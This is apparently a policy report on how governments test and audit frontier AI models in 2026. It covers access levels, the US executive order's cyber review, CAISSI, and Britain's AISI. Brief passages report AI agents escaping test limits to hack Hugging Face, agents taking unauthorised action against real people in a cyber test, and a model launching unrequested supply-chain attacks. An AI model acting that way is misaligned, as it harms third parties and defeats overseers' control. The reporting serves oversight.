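# National audits and international testing of frontier AI models

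## What it means to test a frontier model, and who does it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them in the United States and most of the rest in China, but the models affect people everywhere. Since 2023 several governments have set up public institutes to test frontier models, and some now also want outside auditors to check the companies. Most of these governments have no leading developer at home and depend on foreign companies for access. Britain founded one of the first institutes, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that no major AI developer was British.

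The risks extend beyond the countries where the developers are based. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The authorities had not yet identified the attackers, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham also cited a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. AISI also believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about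 this.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and regulation

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute, for example, compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The result covers only cyber capabilities and does not settle whether anyone should release or use the models.

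An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims, records and practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as a figure for the computing power used in training), and evaluation, which measures the properties of models and of the organisations that run them. Both require access to information that the company does not publish. Auditing goes further than testing. In a case described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, whereas an auditor would ask to see those results.

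American technology companies promised to work with "independent auditors" in the voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That standard is weak if the designers' intentions are in question.

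Audits also differ in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the next level, the auditor uses more non-public information and considers the whole company. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

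A certifier attests that a product, firm or person meets set requirements, so that buyers don't have to repeat the check. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes certifying British firms that evaluate AI in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. AISI would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them, but would not certify any models.

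Regulation consists of rules that a state can enforce. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) offers car safety as a comparison. The US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. AISI and its American counterpart do work similar to the crash tests but have no power to prescribe standards. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces.

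### When a check can take place

Evaluators can first test a model during training, when it passes through many intermediate versions called checkpoints. An evaluator who can query several checkpoints can see whether a dangerous ability is emerging before the developer finishes the model. Auditors can also examine records of training and of how the company allocates its computing power.

A developer may then use the finished model inside the company for weeks or months before any customer sees it, so a test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm during that time. Brundage and colleagues argue that checks must cover this period, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the training of the largest models, had already objected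 in November 2023 that a self-replicating AI could escape from a laboratory before deployment, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The objection has become stronger since companies began to use AI to build their next models, a trend that AISI stressed in its November 2026 letter.

Most government testing has concentrated on the weeks before release. Some evidence suggests that it works. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found and that developers fixed before release. Evaluators are usually short of time. AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation firm, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI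 Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. During longer access, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested.

Anyone can test a model after its release, and for many open-weight models this is a foreign government's first chance to do so. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Models that passed earlier checks also need later ones, because users find ways around safeguards, developers add tools, and further training can bring out abilities that nobody saw at launch. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

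### How much a tester can see

A test's results depend heavily on what the developer lets the tester see and change. Testers with the least access use the public interface like any customer. Refusals and filters then hide much of what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

A developer can instead supply a version of the model without some or all of its safeguards. A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. This lets the tester distinguish a model that cannot help with a cyberattack from one that only refuses to. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the tester sees only the model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning.

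Black-box testing can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Grey-box access includes the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token, or fragment of text. Multiplying these along the answer gives its probability without repeated sampling. Grey-box access also lets the tester observe some of the model's internal activity and train it further on chosen data, which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

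White-box access gives testers full access to a model's internal workings. They can read and alter the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), compute gradients (which show how a change in one part would affect the result), and retrain the model for a goal they choose. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can do all this. The developer of a closed model can offer many of the same tools through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

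Internal records are separate from the model itself. Charnock and colleagues sort them into training data, deployment settings, the company's own evaluations and its safety measures, and describe a range of disclosure for each. For the company's evaluations, the range runs from a yes-or-no attestation to full reports and transcripts of attempted attacks. Fuller disclosure matters because a company might publish only results obtained with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone broke those safeguards.

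They combine these elements into three access levels and suggest a use for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that hang on the results |

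The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues propose the three levels as an interpretation of it.

Developers have reasons to resist giving deeper levels of access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and an attacker with access to gradients might reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably contain these risks with expiring accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site work, as other industries do, but they concede that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

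### From Bletchley to the Network

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in April 2023. On 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Infosecurity Magazine reported two agreements from the same day. A group of governments including the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Germany and the UK, together with the EU, signed an agreement on testing leading companies' models. Eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company appears on the published lists. The word "deepen" did not specify what kind of access the companies would give, or for how long.

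President Joe Biden created an American AI Safety Institute by executive order in the same year, and other countries followed. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

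Institutes then began dropping the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the responsible minister, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the remit the government had promised in 2023, which ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. Kyle kept loss of human control on the list and told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

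In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the body's main role stayed more or less the same. In December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

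CAISI changed its name again in autumn 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre's duties barely changed. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match almost word for word those that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* printed after the 2025 change, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both lists include testing models and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so the centre both examines the industry and advocates for it.

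### The public bodies and their powers

The table covers the Network's members together with India and China. "Not checked" leaves open whether a legal basis, budget or power exists.

| Country or bloc | Body | Legal basis | Official budget | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66 million per financial year | No |
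| US | CAISSI | Part of the standards agency NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | None among its official tasks |
| EU | AI Office | Part of the European Commission; enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Not checked | Enforcement powers under the AI Act |
| Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya | National members of the Network | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
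| India, China | Not members of the Network | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The British figure comes from the AI Security Institute, which also reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The government gave it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The American figure is a maximum. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations provides "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that this was about one-eighth of the British budget, that the centre had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

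The American centre's position is also uncertain. Trump repealed the Biden order that created it, but the centre continued within the Department of Commerce. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the centre into law. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, although Executive Order 14409 provides for a separate review of models with strong cyber capabilities.

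AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. Its larger budget pays for staff and computing power, but it still needs the consent of companies that answer to another government.

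## How the United States reviews its own developers' models

The United States tests frontier models before release through two channels. CAISI, the civilian centre in the Department of Commerce, runs the older one under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump added a second, in which security agencies use secret tests to find models that could be powerful hacking tools. The security agencies have since gained influence over testing, and CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments.

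The change followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would give Mythos to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for government testing before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they completed an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal.

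Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier plan gave the government 90 days to review a model. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out Trump's instruction to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to build the review within 60 days. The War Department acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and defends military networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian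 government systems. The three departments had to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.

These departments develop classified tests to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define either term, and it does not mention CAISI, although NIST is its parent body. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no unusual hacking skill would fall outside it.

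The NSA director then decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others from the War Department. The extent of this power is somewhat unclear, because the director makes "such a determination" and the only determination in the preceding sentence is that of the threshold. Tech Policy Press and other commentators read the phrase as the decision on each model. If it also includes the threshold, the director both sets the standard and applies it. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

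The developer can then ask the government, under a voluntary framework, whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure.

The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't set how long those partners have the model before the public does. It also sets 30 days as a maximum, with no minimum, so a developer could offer the government a few days and still comply. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

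The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and the order contains no criteria for choosing them. These organisations get early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

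| Step | Who acts | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmarks and set the threshold | Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | No |
| Designate a covered frontier model | NSA director, after consulting other officials | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developer and government together | Yes |

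### How voluntary the review is

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. On paper, a developer can therefore decline to take part and still release its model, but it cannot refuse the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said the NSA makes that decision using a benchmark that developers "can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court against the government.

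The text attaches no penalty to the designation, but a company that declined to share a model the NSA had marked as dangerous would have to explain itself to customers and to the security agencies. Mondaq therefore expected that participation might be close to mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

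The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also saw risks for companies that do take part. Officials might ask probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of simulated attacks on it, and the government systems that held the answers would become a target for spies and criminals.

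Which of these worries is better founded depends on how officials treat a company that declines to take part, and no such case is publicly known. Only OpenAI is known to have described its own review. CBS News reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive". OpenAI's satisfaction is weak evidence about whether companies that would rather not take part face pressure to do so.

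### The June restriction on Anthropic

The government has compelled a developer at least once, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to a July briefing by the Congressional Research Service. The agency described this requirement as a different approach from the executive order's and advised Congress to consider how it might affect companies' compliance.

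The model was probably Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* described weeks of conflict between Anthropic and the government after the availability of Mythos 5 changed and Trump tried to blacklist the company. Neither account makes clear whether the restriction also applied to Fable 5, Anthropic's companion model, whether it covered all users or only foreign ones, how long it lasted, or how it ended.

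The legal basis is equally unclear. Officials probably did not rely on Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any power to require permission for a model's release or distribution. Whatever the authority was, the precedent is important for foreign institutes because a developer's willingness to share a model does not secure access if its home government can order it to suspend that access.

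### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, several companies came to Washington to go through the document. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune that day, called it the "current draft", so officials may have left room for changes.

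Officials had no plan to publish the arrangement. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. The public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The known details largely repeat the order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of a model's offensive cyber capabilities before wider release. According to CBS News, as of 10 September neither the government nor a company had to publish the result of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place.

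Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presented the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without legislation or congressional oversight. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to the secrecy. It claims that officials approve releases, although the text of the order disclaims that power. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials exercise it anyway, because they cannot read the framework.

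In response, a White House spokesperson told TechRadar that some tests could contain classified information and that officials had no duty to "broadcast" even the unclassified material. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement over the request in September, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

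The refusal still revealed some facts, because an agency that withholds records in such a lawsuit has to list them. The blog Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the list that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent on 30 October. It covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another record is a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as the record covering the framework's legal authority.

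The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, so officials must have treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials began clearing partners before they had settled the rules. The government withheld the names, saying it had derived them from confidential customer lists. This suggests that a developer's existing customers have the best chance of early access, and that a hospital or utility that has never bought from the company may have little chance. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

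### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Mingyan Liu sets out the most detailed proposal for reform in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026. She mainly objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside a small group of security officials can check the benchmark for errors. A badly designed test could miss a dangerous model or wrongly flag a harmless one, and neither the developer nor the public would find out. She also objects that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a given organisation deserves early access.

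The first objection needs a small qualification, because the director shares the work of building the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA and must consult other officials before deciding. But they all belong to the same administration, and the order provides for no outside check.

Liu proposes that the Department of War name outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for government agencies under long-term contracts. They already handle classified work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would have no financial interest in whether a developer's model crossed the threshold. Security officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services for federal use in a similar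 way.

She wants NIST to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for selecting trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. An electricity company or a hospital could then see whether it qualified, and Congress could see whether officials had favoured anyone.

She concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and trained staff. The time may be harder to manage, because if the assessor has to check each model inside the 30-day window, the agencies have less time for an already short review. Having the assessor check the benchmark itself before any model arrives would avoid most of this delay.

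The research centres are also only partly independent. They do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, and several work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They would find it easier to catch technical mistakes in a benchmark than to resist political pressure over a particular model. Published criteria would do more to prevent favouritism and have fewer drawbacks, since NIST could write them without revealing anything about the tests.

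The closest thing to an official answer to Liu's proposals is the White House's earlier, general defence of secrecy. It supports keeping the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. It is a much less persuasive argument for hiding the rules on who may become a trusted partner.

### What has happened to CAISSI

Before the order, the civilian centre was the government's main tester of unreleased models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from the Biden administration, gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not require the centre to publish its findings. The centre often did, and other researchers could use the results.

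The centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June. Days after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to halt publication while they put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in Hindustan Times. Internal testing continued. Congress began asking about the halt in August, which is sometimes wrongly given as the date it began.

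Garance Burke of the Associated Press returned to the subject on 8 November in a story that PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) and many other outlets reprinted. Officials had tied the pause to carrying out the order, but by then the pause had lasted three months past the order's deadline. The White House did not respond to Burke's specific questions about the centre.

Burke also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Her sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second argument is plausible, since the centre's budget is at most $10 million, but more funding would do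 little for anyone outside the government if the centre could not publish its findings.

The centre has also lost two directors. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Hindustan Times reported that some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

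Officials disagree about what the centre is for. Some complained that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing, while Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted testing to give more weight to security. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. A developer already knows the centre's staff and may find a civilian tester easier to deal with than an intelligence agency whose benchmark it cannot see, so OpenAI's support is poor evidence that the centre is a demanding examiner. It does suggest that the centre's tests are technically competent.

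### The chemistry benchmark

Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers and governments, made one recent piece of the centre's work public in autumn 2026, when it published a benchmark called DualChem. The benchmark was the first product of a research agreement that Scale AI and the centre had announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

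DualChem has 600 questions in fields such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. These questions are more ambiguous than those in most earlier tests of dangerous knowledge, which ask for something openly harmful and record whether the model refuses. Experts selected the DualChem questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the set private because a model that had seen the questions in training could score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

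Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The models' judgements of a question's risk differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

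This finding is useful evidence about safeguards because it suggests that developers cannot rely on a model to refuse a request when it recognizes the danger. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is. Sehwag wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model, but written questions measure that only indirectly, since a correct answer about a synthesis does not show that a beginner could obtain the materials and carry it out in a laboratory.

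## Voluntary access for British testers and its interruption in 2026

AISI can test American models before release only if the companies agree and the American government does not prevent it. Both conditions came into doubt in September 2026, when Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give British testers new models until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British government announced that early testing would continue.

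### The agreements with developers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to its own list of publications. At first it worked closely with its American counterpart. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Late that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

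AISI also deals with each company separately. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". In December 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Developers mainly offer access to models before their public release. This access is voluntary, as The Indian Express noted, and a company that withholds a model breaks no British law.

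In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister in the technology department, answered a parliamentary question about whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach gives AISI no right to access a model that is not yet in use outside its developer.

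The question came up again on 4 September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. She did not mention AISI's access to models.

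### What each side gains

AISI's experts test developers' safeguards by attacking them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI staff, some of whom come from the intelligence agencies, had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested and had induced models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. AISI also tests the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use.

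*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes such a repair during private testing of an OpenAI model released in November. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, received several versions with different safeguards. One early version, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI was repairing a second line of defence, the model's own training.

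The example also suggests a weakness in AISI's bargaining position, since developers can get outside tests elsewhere, while AISI depends on them for access to unreleased American models. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it uses to test its models. AISI can still offer knowledge from the security services that private firms may lack.

Voluntary access gives Britain early warning of what new models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and AISI found that it had improved significantly at simulated multi-step cyberattacks. About a week later, ministers used AISI's findings in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies that AI could now do hacking work that had once required rare expertise.

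### The release of Mythos 5.1

This cooperation continued into the summer. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

By then the American government had already cut off foreign users with an export control directive, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explained. The directive, issued on 12 June, barred everyone who was not an American national from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The government partly relaxed the restriction on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted it less than three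 weeks after it began.

In August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to the newest models. The Financial Times broke the story, and Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* summarised it along with the newspaper's later reporting on Mythos 5.1.

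On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI had not received the model for testing, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend in which AISI would lose access to the most advanced models.

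Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and other companies.

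Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked to meet AISI in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. He wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos 5.1. A parliamentary committee was therefore having difficulty questioning AISI around the time the institute lost access to an important model.

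AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, as de Zoete and a Cabinet Office spokesperson both confirmed. On 28 September AISI published one of its findings: in simulations, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a victim through software or services it trusts. Evidently, not all American developers were shutting AISI out at the start of the month.

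Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is not documented. Some officials in Whitehall suspected that the Trump administration had asked it to, but the Financial Times could not confirm this, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic had said in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. That wording is consistent with the officials' suspicion, but also with Anthropic having decided on its own after the trouble in June.

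AISI's own security is another possible factor. Over the summer AISI disclosed that AI agents running on Mythos 5 in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described changes to make its testing environment more secure. A developer might reasonably hesitate to send the same laboratory a more capable successor with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic has not given this as its reason, and it had similar failures in its own testing.

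### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's summary, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). That office also helps run the review under Executive Order 14409.

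Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The next day a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard reprinted. All three sources were anonymous. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. The request is fairly well supported, because the confirmation came from the government that stood to lose from it. The request's exact wording, its date and the models it covered are still unknown.

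ITPro linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If those were the models in question, it was already too late for pre-release testing when Politico published.

The claim in many accounts that the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is an inference. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far and cited Mythos 5.1 as evidence, but no named person has said that the request came before 1 September or caused the decision. The senior official's claim that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" supports the inference. AISI's early access to Astra seems to count against it, unless American officials had finished reviewing Astra first, which is possible because OpenAI had submitted the model for American review.

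The claim of a settled policy somewhat overstates the case. In late June the same office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework did not yet exist. Any such policy was therefore about three months old in September.

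### The American reason and the British reply

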